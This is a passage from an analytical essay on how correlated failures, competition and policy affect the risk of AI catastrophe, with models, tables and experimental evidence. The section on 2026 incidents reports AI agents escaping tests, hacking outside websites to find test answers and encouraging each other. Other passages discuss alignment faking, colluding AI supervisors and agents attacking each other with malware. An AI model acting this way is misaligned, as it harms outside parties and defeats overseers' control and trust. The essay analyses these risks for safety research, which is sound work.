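In the running example, N developers are N failure points only because the formula assumes that they fail independently and that one failure is enough for a catastrophe. If developers tend to fail together, the total risk is lower than the formula gives. It may also be lower if other AI systems can contain one that goes wrong, unless they share its fault.

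In a common-cause failure, a single flaw or event makes several things fail at once. Ten stalls in a food hall may each have a fire extinguisher, but if all the extinguishers came from one faulty batch, the hall has much less protection than it seems to.

Suppose five developers each have a 5% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the total risk, meaning the chance that at least one fails, is 22.6%. If one shared flaw causes every failure, either all five fail or none does, and the total risk is 5%. In an intermediate case, there is a 2.5% chance of a flaw that makes all five fail. To keep each developer's overall chance of failure at 5%, each must have about a 2.56% chance of failing on its own when that flaw is absent. The probability that nobody fails is then $0.975\times0.9744^5=0.856$, so the total risk is 14.4%.

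Someone who inspected only one developer would find the same 5% in all three cases. Even a perfect safety assessment of each developer would therefore leave the total risk uncertain by a factor of more than four.

A shared flaw can also lead developers to invest less in safety. Suppose the five developers in the running example face an extra 10% chance of a catastrophe that none of them can prevent. A unit of safety is then useful only 90% of the time, which has the same effect as raising its price by a ninth. Each developer's own failure probability rises from 11.7% to 12.6%, and the total risk of catastrophe rises from 46.4% to 54.1%. Research that could remove the flaw would benefit all five, but each would again count only its own gain when deciding whether to pay for it.

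### What real developers have in common

Nobody knows how hard it will be to align very capable systems, that is, to make them reliably do what their developers intend. Suppose there is an 80% chance that alignment is easy, so that each developer has a 1% chance of failing, and a 20% chance that it is hard, so that each has a 21% chance. The average is still 5%. With five developers, the chance that at least one fails is 4.9% if alignment is easy and 69.2% if it is hard, or 17.8% on average. With twenty developers, the average chance of at least one failure is 34%, compared with 64% if each had an independent 5% chance of failing.

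When developers share the same doubt about how hard alignment is, one developer's success is also evidence that the others will succeed. If four of the five build their systems without a catastrophe, alignment is more likely to be easy, and the fifth developer's failure probability falls from 5% to 2.8%. If failures were independent, each with a known 5% chance, the fifth developer's probability would stay at 5% after the first four successes.

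Other accidents are specific to one company. A thief may steal its model, or a manager may skip a check before a release. Such accidents have little to do with how hard alignment is, and each new developer adds its own chance of one.

Developers' training methods are another possible common cause. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven alignment techniques to see which could fail under the same conditions. Three are cheap and fit easily into companies' existing training methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a system's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. In a variant, another AI rates the answers by following written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable system, which may end up outperforming the supervisor.

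All three could fail under the same five conditions:

- AI capabilities advance very far or in sudden jumps.
- Systems start pretending to be aligned early in their training.
- Further training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a system misbehave much more widely.
- Checking an answer is about as hard as producing it.
- Systems behave well in training but generalise from it in dangerous ways.

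The two techniques that use AI supervisors or several AIs could also fail if the AIs colluded. The techniques with the fewest of these weaknesses are much more expensive. One is Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals. Dung and Mai think private companies are unlikely to pay for such methods because doing so might put them behind their rivals. If they are right, competition pushes all the companies towards the same cheap techniques, which makes their failures more alike.

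Their comparison is weak evidence of how closely real failures are linked, because it rests on the researchers' judgement of each technique, which they call exploratory, and covers techniques rather than companies. A shared weakness also doesn't guarantee a shared failure. Two companies might both be unable to detect a system that pretends to be aligned, but only one of them might build such a system.

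Dung and Mai treat shared weaknesses as harmful because correlation between one company's safeguards makes that company more likely to fail. A company may use several safeguards so that it is safe unless all of them fail. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if they were independent, but 10% of the time if they were perfectly correlated. In the example with five developers, the weaknesses were shared between companies, which lowered the total risk by making it less likely that at least one company would fail.

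Both kinds of correlation can occur at once. Suppose five developers each have two safeguards, and each safeguard fails 20% of the time:

| Total risk with five developers | Developers fail independently | Developers all fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Each one's safeguards fail independently | 18.5% | 4% |
| Each one's safeguards fail together | 67.2% | 20% |

If every company relied on the same few feedback techniques, the industry would be close to the bottom right of the table. The total risk there is much lower than if the companies had equally poor but unrelated safeguards, but slightly higher than if each had its own varied set. Risk is lowest when every company uses the same varied set.

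### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) broke into outside organisations' systems during tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Agents that a research firm identified as Google's also tried to break into an outside organisation's system.

The Indian Express' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?* traces incidents at the first three companies to one contractor, Irregular. The Israeli start-up tests models' hacking skills before release, usually in an isolated environment. In these tests, an error in Irregular's settings left the models with internet access, and they attacked real organisations. OpenAI's model, for example, hacked a website with the same name as its fictional target. *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) quotes Irregular's spokesperson calling Meta's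 case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier.

The best-known incident had a different cause. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped an internal test by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators at Hugging Face believe the agents were looking for the answers to their test, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

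Irregular doesn't appear in accounts of the Google case either. In October, the firm Trajectory Labs asked about 40 agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and told them never to give up. The agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the real test, for administrators' passwords and private records. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian-language account, notes that Epoch AI could not confirm for itself which model the agents used.

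These cases support the assumption that there are several failure points, since systems from several companies went beyond what anyone had authorised. Some also had a clear common cause, because one contractor's error affected three rival companies. Such a cause is easier to repair, since correcting one firm's settings protects all its clients. But the error only gave the models an opportunity, which they still had to use. OpenAI's agents did so in July without any help from Irregular, so a tendency to pursue a goal past its intended limits may be something else these systems share.

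None of the incidents was a catastrophe. Hugging Face reported that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently connected with the tests. Most of the incidents happened during hacking tests, and the main model in the July breach had reduced safeguards. They are therefore poor evidence of how likely a released system is to cause a disaster.

The number of known incidents is also a poor guide to a company's failure probability, because a developer that looks for and discloses more failures will appear more dangerous than one that does neither. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, although it had publicly reported only 27 cases. No court has tested these claims.

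Several failures close together don't prove a common cause. In the same month, Microsoft, the US aviation regulator and the bank JPMorgan Chase all had technical trouble, and the US homeland security secretary passed on a suggestion that superintelligent AI might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the explanations were a network-capacity problem, a router installation and a software bug, and that no evidence linked any of them to AI.

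Failures can also spread among copies of the same system. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes how OpenAI's agents exchanged messages during the July attack and cited each other's behaviour as a reason to continue. He warns that something in a shared environment, such as a popular website, could make many agents misbehave at once. Different companies' agents could then fail together if they visit the same sites, even if the companies had trained their models differently.

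### Is each project another risky draw?

In online forums about AI safety, some people compare building advanced AI to drawing balls from an urn, where some balls are aligned systems and others are misaligned. On this view, a misaligned system could do more harm than the aligned ones could prevent, because killing or extorting people is easier than protecting them. So if one project drew an aligned system three months before another drew a misaligned one, the head start would not help much. They conclude that we should improve the mix of balls before drawing and draw as few as possible, which favours having one project instead of several.

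One reply is that the developers would fail or succeed together. The leading companies train the same general type of neural network on much of the same text, and sell similar products. If four of them follow the same approach, disaster depends on whether that approach is dangerous, but if they follow four different approaches, any of the four could cause it. If each approach carries a 5% risk, a second company that copies the first exactly adds nothing to the total, while one with an unrelated approach adds 4.75 percentage points. A small company with unusual methods could therefore add more risk than a large one that imitates the leaders.

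This reply works for flaws in the recipe, but it doesn't cover theft or other accidents specific to one company. In an example from the same debate, attackers have a 50% chance of stealing the model when there is a single project. With three projects, they must divide their efforts, so their chance against each falls to 33%, but their chance of stealing at least one model rises to about 70%. The numbers are invented, and the 70% assumes that the three projects' defences fail independently.

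Others answer that each project is also another chance of success. Suppose every project has an independent 40% chance of solving alignment. With five projects, there is a 92% chance that at least one succeeds, but only a 1% chance that all of them do. With one project, both chances are 40%. Whether five projects are better than one depends on whether one success is enough to protect everyone or one failure is enough to ruin everyone. A company that solved alignment could share its method, or show its rivals that safe systems sell. Sceptics doubt that it would give rivals a valuable secret, or that the rivals would slow down to use it.

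The number of draws from the urn also depends on how many different kinds of system are built, whereas the formula uses the number of developers. One company that trains twenty very different models makes twenty draws. Merging five companies into one reduces the number of draws only if the merged company builds fewer new kinds of system than the five would have built in total.

### Could other systems stop the one that fails?

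Beren (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, argues that a single misaligned AI need not be fatal in a world with many AIs of roughly equal power. The aligned majority could contain it if defending is at least as easy as attacking, much as societies survive having some criminals, but one system might take over if attacking is much easier. If the misaligned AI is contained, people could learn from the first failures and do better with later systems. Beren calls the essay highly speculative, and also warns that competition among many AIs might gradually favour the less aligned ones.

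A small model by the blogger quevivasbien, in *“Redundant” AI alignment*, makes the question more precise. There are $n$ AIs, and each has a capability, $x$, drawn from the same distribution. Each goes out of control with probability $p$. A catastrophe happens if an errant AI escapes the others, and they can stop it only if

$$a\times\max_M\left(M^{-c}\sum_{m=1}^{M}x_m\right)>x_{\text{errant}},$$

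where the sum adds up the capabilities of the $M$ strongest of the other AIs. The collaboration cost, $c$, is how much they lose by working together, and they choose the group size that suits them best. The factor $a$ is below 1 if escaping is easier than catching an escapee. An errant AI might have this advantage because it can hide its intentions until it is ready.

The post builds up to this formula in four cases. Suppose the errant AI has a capability of 10, and there are nine others with 4 each:

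| Case | Combined strength of the others | Errant AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. They can't cooperate | 4 | Escapes |
| 2. They cooperate perfectly | 36 | Stopped |
| 3. Cooperation is costly ($c=0.5$) | 12 | Stopped |
| 4. Cooperation is costly and escape is easier ($c=0.5$, $a=0.5$) | 6 | Escapes |

In the first case, a catastrophe happens whenever the most capable AI goes out of control. Adding more AIs doesn't help, and it makes things worse if more capable AIs are more likely to go wrong. In the second, an AI that goes out of control causes a catastrophe only if it is stronger than all the rest combined, so extra AIs almost always help.

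For the full version, the post assumes that $p$ averages 5%, that $c$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that $a$ is probably below 1. Averaged over the assumed range of $p$, the chance that at least one AI goes out of control is 34% with ten AIs and 91% with 200. These would also be the chances of catastrophe if one failure were enough. quevivasbien reports with 95% confidence that, allowing for containment, the chance of catastrophe is at most 15% with ten AIs and at most 1% with 200.

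Those limits look too low given the stated assumptions. In the middle of the assumed ranges, $c$ is 0.5 and $a$ is about 0.37. The strongest of 200 AIs would then typically be about 15 times as capable as the median one, while the best group opposing it could be only about 10 times as capable as the median. The strongest AI would therefore escape if it went out of control, which puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% or more. If $c$ were 0.25, the group could be about 31 times as capable as the median and would stop it. The protection from having many AIs depends heavily on how well they cooperate, which nobody has measured.

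Redundancy also protects less as the gaps between the AIs' capabilities widen. If each improvement multiplies an AI's capability instead of adding a fixed amount, an AI that happens to improve more often pulls further ahead. In the post's early scenario, the strongest of 200 AIs is typically about 1.4 times as capable as the second strongest. In its later scenario, the strongest is typically nearly three times as capable, and most of the others are too weak to matter. According to quevivasbien, the chance of catastrophe is then quite likely to exceed 10% even with 200 AIs. The post recommends redundancy mainly for the early stages of superhuman AI.

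The model leaves out the possibility that errant AIs help each other, and it draws their capabilities independently. If containment works until too many systems fail at once, correlation has the opposite effect from the one it had at the start. These are the risks for five systems that each have a 5% failure probability, with the same in-between case as before:

| Failures needed for a catastrophe | Independent | Partly linked | All fail together |
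|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 22.6% | 14.4% | 5% |
| At least two | 2.3% | 3.1% | 5% |
| At least three | 0.1% | 2.5% | 5% |

Systems that fail together are safest if one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, but independent systems are safer if it takes two or more. The similarity of today's AI companies is therefore reassuring only if nothing can contain a system that goes wrong. If other AIs are supposed to contain it, they need to be different enough not to fail along with it.

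There is little evidence so far that AIs would restrain each other without being told to. Anderson found no sign that any agent tried to stop or report the others during the July attack, although the agents that joined in may have been the ones already looking for ways to cheat. In an Anthropic experiment he describes, agents with conflicting goals did try to shut each other down, some with self-replicating malware. He recommends that companies monitor an agent with a different model, ideally from a different family, so that whatever makes the agent misbehave is less likely to affect its monitor too.

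## Do people in such situations behave as the model predicts?

The model assumes that each developer works out its best choice and expects its rivals to do the same. Nobody has run an experiment that varies the number of real AI developers, so the evidence comes from laboratory games in which volunteers, mostly students, play for money. Some of these games copy the shared danger and others copy the contest for a prize, but none of those below combines the two.

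### Paying for protection

*Bayesian analysis of deterministic and stochastic prisoner's dilemma games* (Kunreuther, Silvasi and colleagues, 2009) reports an experiment in which 520 people were put into pairs that stayed together for ten rounds. In each round, each player chose whether to pay 12 units of play money for protection. If one player's lack of protection led to a loss, both suffered it, just as all developers would suffer from a catastrophe caused by one.

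In one version, losses were certain. Each player's cost per round was:

| | Other protects | Other doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| This player protects | 12 | 22 |
| This player doesn't | 10 | 16 |

People bought protection 57% of the time, even though the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which players who cared only about their own money would never buy it. Among experienced players, purchases fell sharply in the last two rounds, which suggests that some had been buying protection mainly to keep their partner cooperating.

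In the other versions, going unprotected caused a loss only some of the time, and the researchers adjusted the size of the loss to keep average costs roughly the same. People bought protection 31% of the time when they could see their partner's choices, and 35% of the time when they had to guess them from the losses. These versions are closer to the developers' situation, because a developer's carelessness may not cause a catastrophe.

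People protected themselves least when losses were rare and large. They chose protection 26% of the time when they had a 20% chance of losing 50 units, and 41% of the time when they had a 60% chance of losing 19. An AI catastrophe might be much rarer and would certainly be much larger. Extending the pattern that far would be rash, though, because Kunreuther and colleagues expect that risk aversion may matter more when a loss is unlikely but severe.

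Luck also affected people's choices. Players who hadn't paid when their partner had were less likely to pay in the next round if no loss had followed. A developer that invests too little in safety and sees no harm might likewise conclude that it needn't invest more, and it couldn't correct that mistake after a catastrophe that ended the industry.

These results support the model's prediction that people underinvest in safety when others share the benefit. They also suggest that the model overestimates the problem, because many people paid when it was against their narrow interest. Each game had only two players, so the results can't show whether free-riding gets worse as the group grows.

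### Can a group reach the safe equilibrium?

Shafran (2010), in *Interdependent security experiments*, used larger groups and a game in which everyone buying protection and nobody buying it were both equilibria. In the basic version, seven students each received 30 cents a round and could pay 4 cents for protection that lowered their chance of losing 24 cents. Protection lowered that chance from 40% to 38% if nobody else paid, and from 28% to 8% if all six others did. It was worth the price, on average, only if at least five of the other six also paid.

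Across all versions of the game, groups reached one of the equilibria in only about 3% of the early rounds. Judging from Shafran's totals, players in the basic version bought protection about 37% of the time. Groups didn't drift towards either extreme, although the model would lead us to expect one or the other.

When protection cost 2 cents instead of 4, both equilibria remained, but a player now needed only three others to join in for protection to be worthwhile. Purchases rose to about 63%. *An experimental study of costly coordination* (Goeree and Holt, 2004) also found that people make less effort when effort costs more, even if the equilibria stay the same. The cost of safety may therefore affect how much developers invest even when it doesn't change the equilibria.

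An average of 63% would still be poor protection against a disaster that any one player could cause. If seven people each independently protect themselves 63% of the time, all seven do so in only about 4% of rounds. At 37%, all seven do so in about one round in a thousand.

Shafran also looked for the tipping that Heal and Kunreuther describe. Groups of five played as if they had two more members who had already received free protection. The five bought protection about 6 percentage points more often than players in the basic version, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

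Players didn't respond to each other as the model assumes. Those who had just suffered a loss without protection were about 9 percentage points more likely to buy it in the next round. But they were no more likely to buy protection when it would have been the better choice given what the others had just done.

Hess, Holt and Smith (2007), in *Coordination of strategic responses to security threats*, call coordination failures "pervasive" when everyone chooses at the same time. Groups did better when players moved one after another, as Varian's theory of sequential choices suggests. They also did better when each player's own investment could prevent the largest single threat to that player. Identical AI developers lack this second advantage, because a developer's own system is no more dangerous to it than any rival's.

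### Large groups and pairs

The best-known evidence on the effect of group size comes from *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), which studied a pure weakest-link game. Each player chose an effort from 1 to 7 and received 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own effort. Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 while another chose 1 earned 10 cents.

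Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, gives these results:

| Players | Cost per unit of effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 | 10 cents | 72% reached the lowest effort within ten rounds |
| 14 to 16 | Nothing | 96% reached the highest effort by the fifth round |
| Pairs with the same partner throughout | 10 cents | 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds |
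| Pairs with a new partner each round | 10 cents | No clear trend |

Large groups do so badly because the more players there are, the less likely it is that all of them will choose 7. Compared with choosing 1, choosing 7 earns a player 60 cents more if everyone else chooses 7, and 60 cents less if anyone chooses 1. It pays only if there is a better than even chance that *all* the others choose 7. If each of them is 90% likely to choose 7 and otherwise chooses 1, that chance is 90% with one partner but only 23% with fourteen. Similarly, a developer has less reason to buy safety when it has more rivals that might fail.

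The two kinds of pair show that group size isn't the only thing that matters, since people needed to meet the same partner repeatedly to build up trust. Leading AI companies do face the same rivals year after year, which is hopeful, but an industry of five or ten companies falls somewhere between a pair and a group of fifteen.

The weakest-link game also pushes players towards the lowest choice more strongly than the developers' formula does, because one cautious person can bring the whole group down. In the running example, five identical developers that keep responding to each other's last choices end up at zero safety only if each starts with a failure probability above about 61%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a large group can fail to reach a safe equilibrium, but weaker evidence that developers already investing in safety would stop.

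The formula predicts a collapse with eight or more developers, when no safe equilibrium exists. The laboratory game can't test this prediction either, because its best outcome was always an equilibrium, however large the group.

### Spending to win

In contest experiments, people usually spend more than the theory predicts. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 studies of a contest with the same formula as the running example, but without a catastrophe. In 28 of them, people spent significantly more than the equilibrium amount. The median excess was 72%.

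One experiment, by Lim, Matros and Turocy, varied the number of contestants. The first row below gives their results, and the others follow from it and the formula:

| Number of contestants | 2 | 4 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending above the prediction | 30% | 61% | 230% |
| Predicted spending by each, as a share of the prize | 25% | 19% | 10% |
| Actual spending by each | 33% | 30% | 33% |
| Actual total spending | 65% | 121% | 293% |

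The theory predicts that each contestant will spend less as more people join. Here each contestant spent about a third of the prize's value whether there was one rival or eight, so nine contestants together spent almost three times its value.

This experiment may be an extreme case. Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, reports that experiments mostly support the predicted effect of group size, even though people overspend. Chowdhury and Marini (2023), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reanalysed the studies in the earlier review and found that each extra contestant raises overspending by about 20 percentage points. Their data come from only five Western countries, and their analysis gives small and large studies equal weight.

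Part of the overspending comes from mistakes. In another of Sheremeta's experiments, four contestants competed for a prize of 120, and the theory predicted that each would spend 22.5. People who could spend up to 60 spent 29.3 on average, while those who could spend up to 40 spent 21.0. These averages are close to the 30 and 20 that would result if people picked amounts at random.

Some people also value winning for its own sake. After 30 rounds of a similar contest, Sheremeta offered the participants a contest with a prize of zero, and more than 40% still spent money on it.

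In the running example, a desire to win unexpectedly makes developers slightly safer. Suppose each of five developers values winning itself at 1, in addition to the prize of 1. Each then buys 18.3 units of performance instead of 8.6, but its failure probability falls from 11.7% to 10.6% because a catastrophe would now also deprive it of the pleasure of winning. Overspending on performance by mistake would leave safety unchanged, unless it used up money or time meant for safety.

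### Experiments with an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play an AI race in pairs and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

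The player in front won a prize of 100, or split it if there was a tie. But a winner could lose everything, with a probability equal to a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90% multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development. Unsafe choices were common at all three risk levels, and their frequency did not differ significantly between 60% and 90%.

The rules may explain part of this. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays safe. A player who also always plays safe splits the prize and ends with 59 points. Playing one unsafe round is enough to win the whole prize and adds only a 10% chance of losing it, even when the maximum risk is 90%. That player averages about 99 points when the maximum risk is 90% and 103 when it is 60%, so one unsafe round is better than none in both cases.

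In the experiment, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so. Developers in the running example also become less careful when their rivals do, but only because a reckless rival endangers everyone. Recklessness in the experiment endangered only the player who chose it, so players were presumably trying to keep up with their rival.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The researchers hadn't planned that analysis in advance. The direct effect of a player's position was narrowly statistically significant in one version of their full analysis but not in another.

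*Humans Are More Diverse* extends the same race to as many as five players and replaces people with seven language models. Unsafe choices did not steadily rise or fall as the number of players grew from three to five, and the patterns differed between models. In tests of whether they understood the game, some models recalled the rules well but lost track of the race or miscalculated expected payoffs. Giving them correct arithmetic, or changing the labels for their answers, could change their later choices even though the rules stayed the same. The models are therefore poor substitutes for human players, let alone companies.

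Neither study includes a disaster that harms everyone. A closer test wouldn't be hard to build. In Vecon Lab's *Security Coordination Game Experiment*, any one person's failure to invest may cause the whole system to fail. Researchers could add a contest for a prize and compare groups of two, five and ten.

### Are students good evidence about companies?

Students playing for small sums may be a poor guide to how companies with billions of dollars at stake behave. Shafran's participants earned $9.07 on average for half an hour. Companies can also hire experts, negotiate with rivals and sign contracts, while van Huyck and colleagues allowed no communication. Real developers might therefore coordinate much better than these groups did.

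Experience could also reduce overspending. Chowdhury and Marini found that people overspend less in a repeated contest than in one they play only once. Companies compete for customers all the time, so they may waste less on performance than students do. But no company has experience in avoiding a global catastrophe, and it might not get a second attempt.

Confusion or indifference can't explain all the results, because the same students who dropped to the lowest effort when effort was costly moved to the highest when it was free. When the cost returned, 84% were back at the lowest effort within five rounds.

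The experiments support the model's claims that people underinvest in shared safety and that members of large groups struggle to trust each other, and they suggest that the model underestimates spending on the contest. But the percentages depend on the experiments' small payments and particular rules, so they are not a reliable guide to how careful AI companies will be.

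## What would raise safety: cheaper methods, dearer computing power, new rules or fewer developers?

The total risk is 46% with five developers in the running example. A technical advance could lower it by making safety cheaper. Governments could change the price of computing power, charge developers for the risk they create, set minimum standards or reduce the number of developers. Developers could also agree to share the prize or to slow down.

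### Cheaper safety

Suppose a new method cuts the price of safety by 90%, from 0.01 to 0.001 a unit, while the price of performance stays the same. Each of the five developers then buys 31.5 units of safety instead of 7.5. Each developer's failure probability falls from 11.7% to 3.1%, and the total risk falls from 46% to 14%. Each also buys about 60% more performance, because it is more likely to survive and collect the prize.

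Each developer cuts its safety spending by more than half, from 0.075 to 0.032, because a developer that is already quite safe gains little from becoming safer. If developers had kept spending as much on safety as before, each would have had 75 units, and the total risk would have fallen further, to 6%.

Cheaper safety also helps larger groups. Safety spending now collapses only when there are 24 developers, instead of eight.

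Cheaper performance has no such benefit. It doesn't affect safety in the running example, so the total risk would still be 46%.

### Can safety work backfire?

In the running example, a more capable system is no more dangerous, so developers can offset a safety improvement only by spending less on safety. Real developers might also respond by building something riskier, which economists call risk compensation. The best-known example is Sam Peltzman's 1975 claim that drivers offset most of the improvement in car safety by driving more dangerously.

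In *Notes on risk compensation*, the economist Philip Trammell shows how this could happen with a single AI lab. People outside the lab do an amount of safety work, $S$, and the lab then chooses how capable to make its system, $C$. The chance of survival is $e^{-C/S}$. If everyone survives, the lab gets $C+k$, where $k$ is how much better life without AI is than the catastrophe. Otherwise it gets nothing. The lab therefore maximises

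$$e^{-C/S}\,(C+k),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad C=S-k$$

whenever $S$ is greater than $k$. With less safety work than that, the lab builds nothing dangerous. The table shows the results for $k=1$, first with no limit on capability and then with a maximum of 3.

| Safety work, $S$ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability the lab chooses if there is no limit | 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 29 |
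| Chance of survival if there is no limit | 100% | 61% | 47% | 41% | 38% |
| Chance of survival if capability can't exceed 3 | 100% | 61% | 47% | 74% | 90% |

Without a limit, every increase in safety work beyond 1 makes a catastrophe more likely. The lab accepts this because it prefers a large reward with a 41% chance of survival to a small reward with a 61% chance. If life without AI were as bad as the catastrophe ($k=0$), the lab would offset safety work exactly, and the chance of survival would stay at 37% however much safety work people did. Safety work would raise that chance only if life without AI were worse than the catastrophe.

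With a limit on capability, safety work first increases the danger and then reduces it. Trammell compares this to flying. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes did, hardly anyone would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. But once planes were safe enough for wide use, further improvements made each flight much safer, because pilots and airlines had little to gain from taking more risks.

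The size of the effect in AI depends on how much developers are already holding back. A company that is already building the most capable system it can won't be able to respond to safer methods by building a more capable one. A commenter on the post argued that AI companies weren't showing much restraint. Trammell agreed, but thought there was a good chance that this would change as systems became more dangerous. The evidence from drivers is also inconclusive. Many studies after Peltzman's found little or no risk compensation, but people may take years to notice that something has become safer and change their behaviour.

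Trammell suggests prioritizing safety work on systems that companies are about to release over work on systems they are afraid to release. People will be exposed to the first group anyway, so making those systems safer protects them, whereas making the second group safer may remove the companies' reason for holding them back.

### Dearer computing power

Governments can influence the price of computing power more easily than they can invent safety methods. But developers use computing power for safety as well as performance, so a higher price discourages both. In the running example, doubling the prices of safety and performance raises the total risk from 46% to 68%.

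The result can be different if more capable systems are harder to make safe. Suppose a developer buys $X$ units of computing power for safety and $Y$ for performance, and these produce

$$s=A\,X^{\alpha}\,p^{-\theta},\qquad p=B\,Y^{\beta}.$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how quickly safety and performance grow with the computing power spent on them, $\theta$ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises, and $A$ and $B$ are constants. The running example has $\alpha=\beta=1$ and $\theta=0$.

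Suppose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay at 1, the price of computing power doubles, and each developer buys half as much for each purpose. Its system is then half as capable and gets half as much safety work. If $\theta=0$, the work needed to make the system safe doesn't depend on its capability, so safety halves. If $\theta=1$, the work needed also halves, so safety doesn't change. If $\theta=2$, the work needed falls to a quarter, so the system is twice as safe.

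In general, halving both purchases multiplies safety by $2^{\theta\beta-\alpha}$. Dearer computing power therefore raises safety if

$$\theta>\frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

*Safety and performance with competing managers* states this rule without proof. Jensen and colleagues checked it numerically for two identical developers. Their introduction states the condition in terms of elasticities (the percentage changes in safety from a 1% change in each kind of spending) but reverses the comparison. Their formal claim and equations agree with the rule above.

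The rule can be proved for any number of identical developers. In a symmetric equilibrium where developers buy both safety and performance, each one's spending on the two is

$$rX=\alpha G,\qquad rY=\beta\,(K-\theta G),$$

$$\text{where}\quad G=q(1-q)^N\left(\frac{1}{N}+d\right)\quad\text{and}\quad K=(1-q)^N\,\frac{N-1}{N^2}.$$

$G$ is the value to a developer of a small proportional increase in its safety, and $K$ is the value of the same proportional increase in its performance, before counting the harm to safety. Neither contains the price, so at any given failure probability developers spend a fixed amount of money on safety and a fixed amount on performance, and doubling the price halves what they buy. They then adjust their spending as the failure probability changes. If they start from the safer equilibrium and $\theta$ isn't negative, this adjustment affects the size of the change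 in safety but can't reverse its direction.

The same argument works if only the winner can cause a catastrophe, and Jensen and colleagues report that the rule holds in both cases. But the argument assumes that a catastrophe harms developers equally however capable their systems are. If more capable systems cause worse catastrophes, more expensive computing power also limits the damage. Developers would then have less to lose from a catastrophe, which would make them less careful.

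Even when the rule implies that a higher price improves safety, the benefit may be small. Suppose five developers each start with a 5% failure probability, so the total risk is 22.6%. With $\alpha=\beta=1$, doubling the price raises the total risk to 32% if $\theta=0$, but lowers it only to 21% if $\theta=2$. When $\theta=2$, the developers spend about 30% more on performance because they are more likely to survive, and this again makes safety harder to achieve.

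Nobody has measured $\theta$ for the kind of safety that prevents a catastrophe. Jensen and colleagues mention work by Bai and others in which language models' helpfulness and harmlessness both improved with model size, at similar rates. Harmlessness here mostly concerns what a chatbot will say, so the finding is weak evidence about whether a much more capable system would be safe.

A tax only on computing power used for performance would be a better policy, because it would raise safety whenever $\theta$ is above zero. A subsidy only for safety would always raise it. But developers can use the same chips for both purposes, so a government would need to know how each developer was using them.

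### Charging for risk

A charge on the risk itself would avoid this problem. Suppose each developer pays an amount $t$ for each unit of its own failure probability, so that a developer with a 10% chance of failure pays $0.1t$. It pays this in advance, whether or not there is a catastrophe. It then buys safety until

$$\left[\sigma^{N-1}\left(\frac{1}{N}+d\right)+t\right]\sigma'(s)=r.$$

At the joint optimum, one more unit of safety must be worth its cost to all N developers together:

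$$N\,\sigma^{N-1}\left(\frac{1}{N}+d\right)\sigma'(s)=r.$$

The two conditions match if

$$t=(N-1)\left(\frac{1}{N}+d\right)\sigma^{N-1},$$

where $\sigma$ is each developer's chance of not causing a catastrophe at the joint optimum. The charge is what the other developers would lose in a catastrophe, multiplied by the chance that none of them causes one anyway.

With five developers, the other four together have 4.8 to lose, and there is an 83% chance that none of them fails. The charge is therefore about 4 per unit of failure probability, or four times the value of the prize. Each developer lowers its failure probability to 4.5% and pays about 0.18. The total risk falls to 20.5%.

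With no charge, each developer expects a payoff of −0.52. The charge would lower that to −0.57 if the government kept the money, but raise it to −0.39 if the government returned it. A developer's refund can't depend on its own payment, because that would weaken the incentive, but the government could divide each developer's payment among the other four.

The charge also removes the zero-safety trap, because a developer can save money by being safer even if everyone else is certain to fail. This also works with eight developers, where a charge of about 6 would hold the total risk at 27% instead of 100%.

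These charges reflect only the developers' losses. If the public would lose another 100 prizes, the charge for five developers would have to be about 101. Each would then spend about one prize on safety and about one more on charges. Any developer that could safely leave would do so unless it got most of the charges back.

A regulator would also have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. Subsidising safety spending might be easier, because the regulator can check that spending in a company's accounts. In the running example, paying four fifths of each developer's safety costs would also bring five developers to the joint optimum, at a total cost of about 0.85. But a subsidy wouldn't remove the zero-safety trap, because a developer whose rivals were certain to fail would still have to pay part of the cost of any safety work and would gain nothing from it. Developers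 might also label ordinary development work as safety.

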